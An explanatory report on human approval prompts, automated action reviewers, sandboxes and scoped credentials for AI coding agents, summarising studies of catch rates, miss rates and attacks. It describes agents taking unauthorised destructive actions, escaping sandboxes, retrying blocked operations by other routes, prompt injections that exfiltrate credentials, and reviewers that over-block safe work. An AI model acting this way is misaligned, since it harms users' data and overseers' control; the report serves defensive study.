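Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of guessing wrong, the user has a 14% chance of catching the mistake when asked, and each question interrupts the user for 20 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, though 14% is close to the catch rate among Anthropic's paid testers. If a wrong guess would take four hours to repair, asking saves about 40 seconds on average (0.02 × 14,400 × 0.14), twice the length of the interruption, so the agent should ask. If the user could undo the mistake in five minutes, asking saves less than one second, so the agent should act without asking. The break-even repair time is just under two hours, or 28 minutes if the user catches 60% of errors.

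The rule works with averages, so it gives too little weight to a loss the user could never recover from. It also needs an estimate of *p*, which agents don't seem to make very well. In UnderspecBench, they acted in about 60% of runs even when the target was at its vaguest.

The catch rate also changes during a session. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 5%, asking about the four-hour loss saves only 14 seconds on average, less than the 20 seconds the prompt takes, although the command is just as dangerous as before. If the catch rate falls in a straight line, each needless prompt lowers it by about 0.24 percentage points. If ten later prompts each guard against that four-hour loss, one needless prompt takes 20 seconds of the user's time and reduces the time those later prompts save by about 7 seconds in total. This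 estimate is rough because the early and late results came from different testers.

An approval prompt protects the user only if they notice an error that nobody has pointed out. A question such as "Do you mean job 4127 or job 4172?" shows the user which fact the agent is missing, and they can't answer it with a reflexive yes. For such questions, *d* is the chance that the user knows the answer and the agent then uses it. If *d* is 90% and the agent would otherwise choose between two equally likely jobs, asking saves 135 seconds on average, even when the mistake takes only five minutes to undo. Highlighting a recommended answer would probably bring back some reflexive answers, since the analysts in Anthropic's experiment chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time.

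### Looking for the answer first

The agent can often find the missing fact without asking. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 recorded coding sessions and found that 56% of users' first instructions left out something the task turned out to need. Of the useful requirements users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. Agents also ask for information they already have. In *PersonaCUABench*, 53% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

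Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, worked out when an agent should stop searching and ask. Let *r* be the chance that the records contain the answer, and *s* the chance that one search finds it if it's there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

*r* × *s* × (1 − *s*)^*k* ÷ (1 − *r* + *r* × (1 − *s*)^*k*)

If *r* is 60% and *s* is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance of success falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two. Eventually, another search takes more effort than it is likely to save.

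Their model also covers several agents that share one busy person, with separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time they take to answer, and for the delay. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while the question waits. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one first. The best order for answering questions depends on all the waiting tasks together, so agents can't each work out their own priority. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy based on this model reduced the total penalty by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules. The model optimistically assumes that the system knows *r* and *s* and that people always answer correctly.

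### Where to place checks in a long task

A task with many steps needs scheduled checks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that step on.

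The researchers turned this pattern into a model of the user's time. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step *i* is right, and the next check comes at step *j*. Let *V*(*i*) be the shortest expected time from step *i* to the end of the task. The expected time with a check at *j* is:

time to confirm step *j*
+ P(no errors up to *j*) × *V*(*j*)
+ the sum, over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(first error at *m*) × [time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo steps *m* to *j* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

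The algorithm starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards, choosing the *j* that gives the shortest time from each point. It places checks closer together when steps are unreliable or slow to redo, and further apart when confirming is slow.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end.

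| | Change in completion time with scheduled checks |
| :--- | ---: |
| All tasks | −13.5% (265 to 229 seconds) |
| Shopping | −17.4% |
| Image editing | −7.5% |
| Cooking game | −15.6% |
| Error early in the task | about −29% |
| Error in the middle | about −2% |
| Error late in the task | +4.5% |

Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks and 7 preferred checking at the end. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. Each check was 38% faster on average, because people had to think about only the most recent steps.

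The time saving would probably be smaller in everyday use. Every run in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracies the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would contain none, and extra checks in those runs would only add time. The researchers also assumed that users recognise an error whenever they check, which amounts to setting *d* at 100%. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people would start to click through the checks.

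More accurate agents would need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got each step right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, only the final check remained. About 15% of runs at that accuracy would still contain an error, but redoing that work would take less time than adding more checks. Because the model includes only time, this reasoning fails when a step sends an email or permanently deletes a file. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later versions should require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

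### When an answer comes too late

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests how quickly a missing fact loses its value by removing one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplying it partway through. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tool-use tasks and on coding tasks. "Goal" means the instruction didn't make clear what the agent should produce, and "input" means it didn't specify which data to use.

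| Agent gets the missing fact | Tool use, goal | Tool use, input | Coding, goal | Coding, input |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, an agent that learned the goal late did no better than one that never learned it, because it had already spent most of its steps on the wrong thing. In the coding tasks, agents that got the missing fact succeeded more often than those that never did, even when they got it 90% of the way through the task. This contradicts the paper's summary, which generalises from the tool-use result and warns that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each cell covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and a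 third set, of office tasks, was too hard to show a clear effect for goals. Agents should still ask about the goal early, but a coding agent that realises halfway through that it has been guessing should ask then.

Human clients also tend to settle requirements early. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between clients and freelance developers on the hiring platform Upwork. Of the requirements that were missing from the first request and came up later, an average of 69% did so in the first quarter of the conversation. The study also built 100 tasks from such jobs and made agents ask all their questions before writing any code. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted but delivered fully working software in only 67% of tasks. Early questions suit an agent that will run overnight, since the user is still there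 to answer them.

### Getting agents to ask useful questions

Gulati and colleagues gave models a tool for asking the user questions in 300 sessions whose tasks were missing information. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never used it. GPT-5.2 used the tool more than twice as often as Sonnet but completed 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with Sonnet's 11%. Newer models have replaced all three, but the results fit the earlier evidence that a model with such a tool still has to judge when to use it.

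*CLEAT* directly trains an agent to judge whether a question is worth asking. From the same point in a conversation, the training system runs the agent several times with a particular question inserted and several times without it. The difference in average score is the value of the question. Suppose an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, so the question has no value. Asking when the user needs to arrive could determine which flight to pick.

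A small controller model learns to predict these values, and the agent asks when the best available question has a predicted value above zero. Both models keep training together, because a question becomes less valuable as the agent gets better at managing without it. In tests with simulated users and a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the method had the highest average score in all ten settings. Its travel-planning score was 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method, but in telecom support its lead was under one point, well within the variation between training runs. Because the threshold is zero, *CLEAT* accounts for the user's time only where the benchmark's score does. Otherwise *c* is zero, and the agent will interrupt for any gain, however small.

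Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the burden of interruptions. They gave eight models customer-service and shopping tasks and penalized every question, with an added penalty for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. With no limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

| Limit on questions | Cut in attention cost | Drop in task score (from 49.4) | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
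| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| One | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

A one-question limit loses half the benefit of asking, as the last column shows. The abstract instead reports that these limits preserve 86–94% of the score, which makes them look better than they are because agents earn most of the score without asking anything. Telling the models to ask sparingly cut the cost by only 16%, so a limit enforced by the software worked much better. Having the agent check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers saved another 13%.

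Some models were much better at asking questions than others. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A low limit on questions therefore suits a model that asks badly but would hurt the performance of one that asks well.

Needless questions are also tiring. When two human raters compared pairs of transcripts with the same number of questions, they found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. Their judgments depended on whether the questions were worth asking, and the length of the questions made little difference. Too many questions can also distract the agent. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that allowing a moderate number of questions raised success from about 15% to over 21%, but that excessive questioning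 was counterproductive.

### Approving a whole plan

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent describes what it intends to do and waits for approval before changing anything. This can replace dozens of prompts with one decision, and users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans.

Sixteen people compared *Waypoint* (2026), a tool for reviewing and authorising a coding agent's plans, with another interface. They found it easier to comment on particular parts of the plan with *Waypoint* (average rating 4.71, compared with 3.25), and 15 of the 16 felt they better understood what the agent would do. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan alone (3.88, compared with 3.38), but that is an improvement only if the plans are good, and these ratings don't show whether people caught more bad ones.

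In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of agents as everyday assistants, users could add, edit and split the steps of a plan before the agent carried it out one step at a time. This lets users fix a plan that is mostly right, which they can't do with a yes-or-no prompt.

A plan can include only what the agent knows when writing it. Liu and colleagues gave agents software and research tasks with incomplete instructions. The missing requirements were in the project itself. Success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with full instructions, and plan mode didn't close the gap. A user who only partly understands the task may not notice what the plan leaves out.

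Problems can also arise after the user approves a plan. No plan written beforehand would have mentioned the PocketOS deletion, which came only after the agent ran into a credential problem. Approving a plan is safer if the software stops the agent when it tries something the plan doesn't cover. For that to work, the plan must state both the agent's steps and its limits, such as which folders and servers it may change.

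### What a prompt should show

The text of a shell command may not reveal what it will change. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which developers run to clear old build files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one folder it removes only the build files, and in another it removes the source code and the project's entire history, but the confirmation prompt would look the same in both.

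For the branch deletion described at the start, a better prompt might be: "Delete 14 branches from the shared server. Three contain work that isn't saved anywhere else. This can't be undone from your computer." The agent shouldn't write this description from its own beliefs, because the prompt would then repeat any mistake the agent had made. The PocketOS agent, for example, would have described its deletion as affecting only the test environment.

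Caper, the system in *Shall We Approve?*, instead observes a command's effects by running it in a copy of the workspace. It records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and which servers the command tried to contact, then either keeps the result or restores the original. A second model reads the report, so the tests don't show whether people would understand it. Showing that model the real effects reduced both harmful outcomes and needless blocks, while showing it predicted effects reduced only harmful outcomes. A trial run also can't show every effect. Caper cuts off the network because it can't reverse changes made elsewhere, so it could report an attempt to delete remote branches but not what the deletion would destroy.

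Reversibility is a good basis for deciding which actions need a prompt. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system in which people and agents work together, requires approval before the agent submits a form, sends an email or buys something, but not before an ordinary web search. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants who wanted no interruptions while it searched their files still wanted to confirm before it sent an email. The paper recommends a preview before any action that is irreversible or visible to other people. Rare, serious prompts could also look different from routine ones, as the changing warnings in the app-store experiment did.

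Permission prompts also need to let users refuse in two ways. A user who rejects a deletion may object only to that command, perhaps because it names the wrong folder, or may not want the agent to delete anything. If the software reports only that the user rejected the command, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. When Caper blocks a command, it gives the agent a reason and tells it not to retry the same operation in another form. A prompt could offer both "not this command" and "no deletions in this task". The software would have to enforce the second, because compaction can remove the instruction from the conversation.

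### Which designs people have tried

Few of these designs have faced real users, and the studies that did involve people mostly measured time or opinions.

| Design | Who took part | What the study measured |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Scheduled checks (Zhou and colleagues) | 48 people with a simulated agent | Time and preference |
| Plan review (*Waypoint*) | 16 people | Ratings of understanding, control and trust |
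| Limits on questions (*Ask Less, Ask Better*) | Simulated users, plus two people who rated transcripts | Task score and effort |
| Trained questions (*CLEAT*) | Simulated users | Task score |
| Reports of effects (*Shall We Approve?*) | A model as the approver | Harmful outcomes and needless blocks |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests safety more directly, because it had people approve or deny both unsafe and legitimate requests. Its 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces contained identical facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions by time and the other linked them to their combined consequences. Comparing them separates the effect of organisation from that of extra information. With 20 people per interface, the study could detect only fairly large differences.

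Commercial products mostly use older methods. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was running, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. The researchers found a drawback in every common remedy for approval fatigue. An "always allow" button gradually widens what the agent may do, and nothing narrows it again. Approving everything inside a sandbox limits the work the agent can do. They preferred prompts that adapt to the risk of each action, but found no product that used them.

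The popularity of human approval shows only that vendors find it easy to build and explain. Wang, Li and Tian treat that popularity as large-scale evidence that approval works, but the 13.6% catch rate is a more direct test. They also write that no deployed system relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, which was already doubtful in April because Anthropic had released auto mode in March.

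## Automated review in place of permission prompts

In the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March 2026, most tool calls never reached the reviewing model. Claude Code read and searched files without review because those actions can't change anything. It also edited files inside the project without review, because developers can inspect and undo those edits with version control, and ran any call that a narrow allow-rule covered. The model reviewed everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

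### How the reviewer decides

The reviewer model first answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions are to err toward blocking. Most calls pass this filter and run. If the filter flags a call, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Reasoning takes time and money, so Anthropic uses it only for flagged calls.

More than twenty rules describe what to block, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and interfering with shared systems. A few exceptions allow routine actions that technically match a rule, such as installing packages the project already lists. The reviewer also checks whether the user authorised the action, and anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question,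 not an instruction. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account, and the reviewer blocked it because the role didn't match the request.

When the automated reviewer refused an action, the agent received the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code went back to asking the user for permission. It ended unattended runs at the same limits because no one was there to ask.

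The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly concluded a deletion was safe could mislead the reviewer, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved it. Anthropic also withholds the results of tool calls from the reviewer, because they can include files or web pages where an attacker has planted instructions. A separate scanner checks those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they appear to contain an attack.

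This leaves the reviewer without some of the facts it needs. If the agent cancels a job by its number and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. When Anthropic showed the reviewer everything, it did worse on overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), by Apollo Research, a safety company that tested auto mode for Anthropic, still lists how much a reviewer should see among the important considerations for developers.

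### What has changed since March

Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that by late November, Sonnet 5 had replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the usual reviewer, and Anthropic's servers handled the review in many sessions. The reviewer also had more information. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code checks for such changes and tells the reviewer whether there are any.

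Anthropic made some rules stricter. The reviewer is now supposed to refuse any attempt to send code or secrets to an untrusted outside destination, even if the user asks. For many other risky actions, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent would overwrite.

Other rules became looser. In March, Willison quoted a rule against uploading changes straight to a project's main branch, which skips review by colleagues. Auto mode now allows such uploads by default. Unattended runs also continue after repeated refusals, although the blocked actions still don't run. Most refusals now include only the rule the action matched, without a written explanation.

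### The March error rates

Anthropic tested the reviewer on about 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, 52 real overeager actions, and about 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Safe calls blocked | Overeager actions let through | Data leaks let through |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% (850) | 6.6% (3 or 4) | 1.8% (18) |
| Filter plus reasoned judgment | 0.4% (40) | 17% (9) | 5.7% (57) |

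The second stage unblocks about 810 safe calls but lets through five or six more overeager actions. The limit of twenty refusals helps explain why Anthropic accepted this tradeoff. Wrongful refusals would use up the limit after about 235 safe calls on average with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

Most refusals may still be wrong. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 calls, the reviewer would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 safe ones, so only about one refusal in six would be correct. The agent usually needs just one retry after a wrongful refusal, but users who see many of them might start overriding refusals without much thought. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many refusals were justified.

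The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used those actions to tune the fast filter and to decide what the reviewer should see, which probably makes the miss rate somewhat lower than it would be on new cases. The set also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. One user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on the server, although the request didn't mention overwriting anything. The reviewer could also treat approval of one action as permission for a later, similar one.

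Anthropic had already warned against this in the reviewer's instructions and couldn't find a rewording that did more good than harm. People sometimes give consent in vague terms. A developer who says "clean up the PR" may fully expect a force-push, and a reviewer that requires exact words will block work the developer wanted.

### Harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison, 6.3% of flagged manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions contained serious unrequested harm, and the manual rate was higher at every severity level tested. This gap could come entirely from how the safety systems chose which sessions to flag. For example, if people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, 63 sessions in each might contain serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including those 63, the manual rate would be 6.3%. In auto mode, they would also flag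 many sessions because the reviewer blocked something. If that brought the total to 2,625, the 63 harmful sessions would make up only 2.4% of it, even though auto mode was no safer.

Selection could also make auto mode look worse than it is. If blocking an action keeps a session from being flagged, the flagged auto mode sessions will mostly be those where the reviewer failed to block the action. People may also use auto mode for longer tasks, which give an agent more chances to do damage. Anthropic could largely remove the problem by reporting harmful sessions as a share of all sessions in each mode, adjusted for session length.

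Separately, the 2.4% may be too low because of grading errors. The grading model had to judge how explicitly the user had asked for each action, which is the judgment auto mode's reviewer gets wrong most often. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would have counted some of the reviewer's misses as harm the user had requested. Having people regrade a sample would show whether this happened.

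### Codex's reviewer

OpenAI relies on the sandbox for most actions and uses its reviewer only when Codex asks to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but went to the reviewer instead, which refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

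The reviewer is also a Codex agent, and OpenAI lets it see more than Anthropic's reviewer does. It reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It may therefore be able to trace where a job number came from, but it also reads the agent's account of events and any hostile text in the results.

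Codex ends the agent's turn if the automated reviewer refuses three actions in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can overrule a refusal for one specific action, and the reviewer then checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real ones. OpenAI wrote its own test cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

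The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. OpenAI treats this as a measure of usability, so it counts refusals as friction. But if users had been approving requests carelessly, some of those refusals may have been correct.

A reviewer that checks only actions crossing the sandbox boundary can't protect anything inside the sandbox. If the agent deletes the wrong file in a folder it has permission to write to, no review takes place.

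### When the request leaves out the limits

Before UnderspecBench, several of the same researchers built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. The requests involve cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up branches and leftover files. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on them shortly after auto mode came out. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

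Of the 253 changes, 93 were edits to project files, which skip the reviewer. The reviewer judged the other 160, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised changes and blocking 31.9% of the authorised ones. The file edits mattered most in the cleanup tasks, where, if the usual command wasn't available, agents edited files that recorded the system's state. Reverting such an edit through version control may not help once a running system has acted on it. In November, ordinary edits inside the project still skipped review, but edits to certain protected files didn't.

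The researchers see no contradiction between their higher figure and Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their figure is more relevant to a developer who gives vague instructions for work on shared systems.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They then added a sentence to each request to state its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

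| | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Unauthorised approved, limits stated | Authorised blocked, limits stated |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, the reviewers barely distinguished unauthorised actions from authorised ones. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of unauthorised actions and 37% of authorised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two reviewers blocked authorised actions slightly more often than unauthorised ones.

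The table can't be used to rank the products because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. Yang and colleagues also configured Codex to send commands for review that it would normally run inside the sandbox.

For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the limit the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the user might have wanted only their own files deleted, but nobody had said so. It seems harsh to call it an error when a reviewer allows such an action. But Anthropic's instructions treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised, and a reviewer that followed them strictly would have blocked these actions. It would also have blocked many of the authorised ones, which came from equally vague requests.

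A stronger reviewing model didn't solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's wrongful blocks on another set of 224 actions rose from 23 to 134. OpenAI had reported that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intentions, but that finding may not extend to requests with unstated limits.

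Yang and colleagues also measured how withholding tool results affects a reviewer's accuracy, using ten setups based on Qwen Code's reviewer. Adding the results didn't reduce misses overall when requests were vague, but cut them from 9% to 2% when requests included the limits. The effect was largest for job cancellations, where the command may contain only a number. Even with the limits included, reviewers missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations without the results, compared with 4% when the results included the job's owner.

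Codex had a different weakness. Its reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with stated limits, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, but blocked all 46 high-risk actions with the same authorisation rating. In nearly all of the 16 approvals, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, small or contained.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. But Yang and colleagues wrote those sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the stated limits were always complete and correct. Users will forget some limits, and the study didn't test incomplete statements.

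### Objections to automated review

Anthropic designed most of the tests of its automated reviewer. Qu and colleagues point out that vendors' own tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases. Anthropic published the reviewer's 17% miss rate, which it called "the honest number", and paid for outside testing. After a two-week exercise by Apollo Research, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and the reviewer's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

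In another commissioned test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions worked under auto mode. But on average only 0.09% worked against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, which is much clearer evidence of added protection, though the sandbox may account for some of the drop.

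Willison accepted in August that auto mode was better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation that it could resist attacks. Later that month, a researcher demonstrated a successful attack in a laboratory. Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode* cautions that such a small test can't show how likely an ordinary user is to be successfully attacked.

Independent evidence on honest mistakes is now available, and it is much less favourable than Anthropic's. There is even less evidence outside coding. Anthropic notes that its August data apply only to Claude Code, yet it has since extended auto mode to most of its other apps.

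Anthropic also hasn't released auto mode's source, so outsiders can't inspect the reviewer, and *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, could measure auto mode only inside Claude Code. Users can, however, print the reviewer's rules, edit them, and look through the actions it refused. OpenAI publishes the code and policy for Codex's reviewer. But a model still has to interpret the rules, and its verdicts vary. In Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Willison objected to this unpredictability in March and preferred a sandbox. Anthropic concedes that any defence like the reviewer will sometimes miss something.

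A reviewer may also share the agent's mistakes, especially when both come from the same company. The usual reply is that they have different jobs. The agent has to finish the task, while the reviewer only has to judge one action and, in auto mode, is not shown the agent's justifications. This helps when the agent has rationalised a bad action, but not when both models lack the same fact. In Yang and colleagues' common test, nine reviewing models from several companies missed between 29% and 87% of the unauthorised actions, so using another company's reviewer probably wouldn't be enough.

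Auto mode's reviewer is supposed to enforce restrictions such as "don't push", but it finds them by rereading the conversation. If compaction removes a restriction, both the agent and the reviewer can lose it.

Often only the user knows the missing fact. A user who sees a colleague's folder named in a deletion request may recognise it at once, while a model has no information showing that the folder was off limits. The paid testers' poor catch rate doesn't rule this out, since they weren't working on their own files. A clarifying question would also reveal the restriction, but auto mode discourages such questions.

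Automated review may also leave users less prepared to step in. After the reviewer refuses three actions in a row as dangerous, auto mode passes the decision to a user who may not have looked at a command for hours. Manual prompts don't seem to prepare users well either, given how poorly the paid testers did late in their sessions. Users might pay more attention to a rare prompt that follows several refusals than to their hundredth routine one. Nobody has measured this, but a vendor could plant commands in such prompts and compare people who have used auto mode for months with people who still approve every action.

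## Limits and rules set before the agent starts

A limit that software enforces works as well on the five-hundredth command as on the first, even if nobody is watching. But someone has to choose it before knowing what the agent will try to do.

Suppose a company keeps three databases with a hosting provider: the live one, one of last year's orders that the accountants still use, and an abandoned test copy. A developer tells an agent to "delete the old database", meaning the test copy, but the agent picks last year's orders. The limits set before the agent started determine whether the company loses those orders.

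### Sandboxes for files and networks

In Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands can change files only inside the project folder and contact only approved internet domains. The same limits apply to any program a command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox needs both limits. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain full network access.

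Commands that stay inside the sandbox can run without a permission prompt. In Anthropic's own use, this cut prompts by 84%. At that rate, a developer who would have seen 100 prompts would see 16, well below the 50 after which Anthropic's paid testers did worst. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, and the 84% figure doesn't measure how much damage the sandbox prevented.

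The sandbox may not protect last year's orders, because the agent can delete them with one request to the hosting provider. The developer gets a prompt if the provider's domain isn't on the approved list. But if the developer approved the domain earlier, perhaps so that the agent could inspect the test copy, the request goes through without a prompt.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar gap in Cowork. Its sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. An outside report showed that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could get Claude to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's token, and concluded that approving a domain grants access to every capability available there.

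According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to the agent's built-in file tools, which follow the permission rules instead. When the agent controls the screen, it works on the real desktop rather than in the sandbox. Sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer by default. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code's default is to show a warning and run commands without it.

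Some tools, including Docker, don't work inside the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent can ask to run it outside, which brings back the permission prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that repeated requests like this push users to turn sandboxes off. In the paper's tests of commands with hidden side effects, Codex hit a sandbox restriction each time and asked to rerun the command outside. The prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do.

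A stronger sandbox suits people who can't judge shell commands. Anthropic built Cowork around a virtual machine for this reason, as its users are mostly office workers. But the isolation meant that the software employers use to detect attacks on company computers couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but they can't use them for live monitoring.

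Sandboxes are most valuable when users unknowingly ask an agent to do something harmful. In a security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a set of ordinary-looking instructions. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude completed it in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and readable files would work against such an attack, because defences that check for departures from the user's request had none to detect.

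Agents sometimes escape sandboxes too. Anthropic has seen Claude models do so to finish a task. McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents in which Claude crossed the intended boundary of a test environment.

### Narrow, expiring credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that gives a program access to a service. If the agent's token works only for the test copy, the hosting provider will refuse to delete last year's orders even if nobody notices the agent's mistake.

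The web version of Claude Code keeps the developer's real GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. The agent gets a limited credential, and a separate program checks each request before adding the real one. For example, it checks that the agent uploads only to the branch chosen for the task. This should also stop an agent from deleting a colleague's remote branch, because git sends the deletion as an upload to that branch.

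Credentials can also expire. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a system that withdraws each permission when the agent finishes the subtask that needed it. The agent then can't use that permission later for something else. Expiry wouldn't prevent the wrong deletion in the example, because the agent makes its mistake while the permission is still valid.

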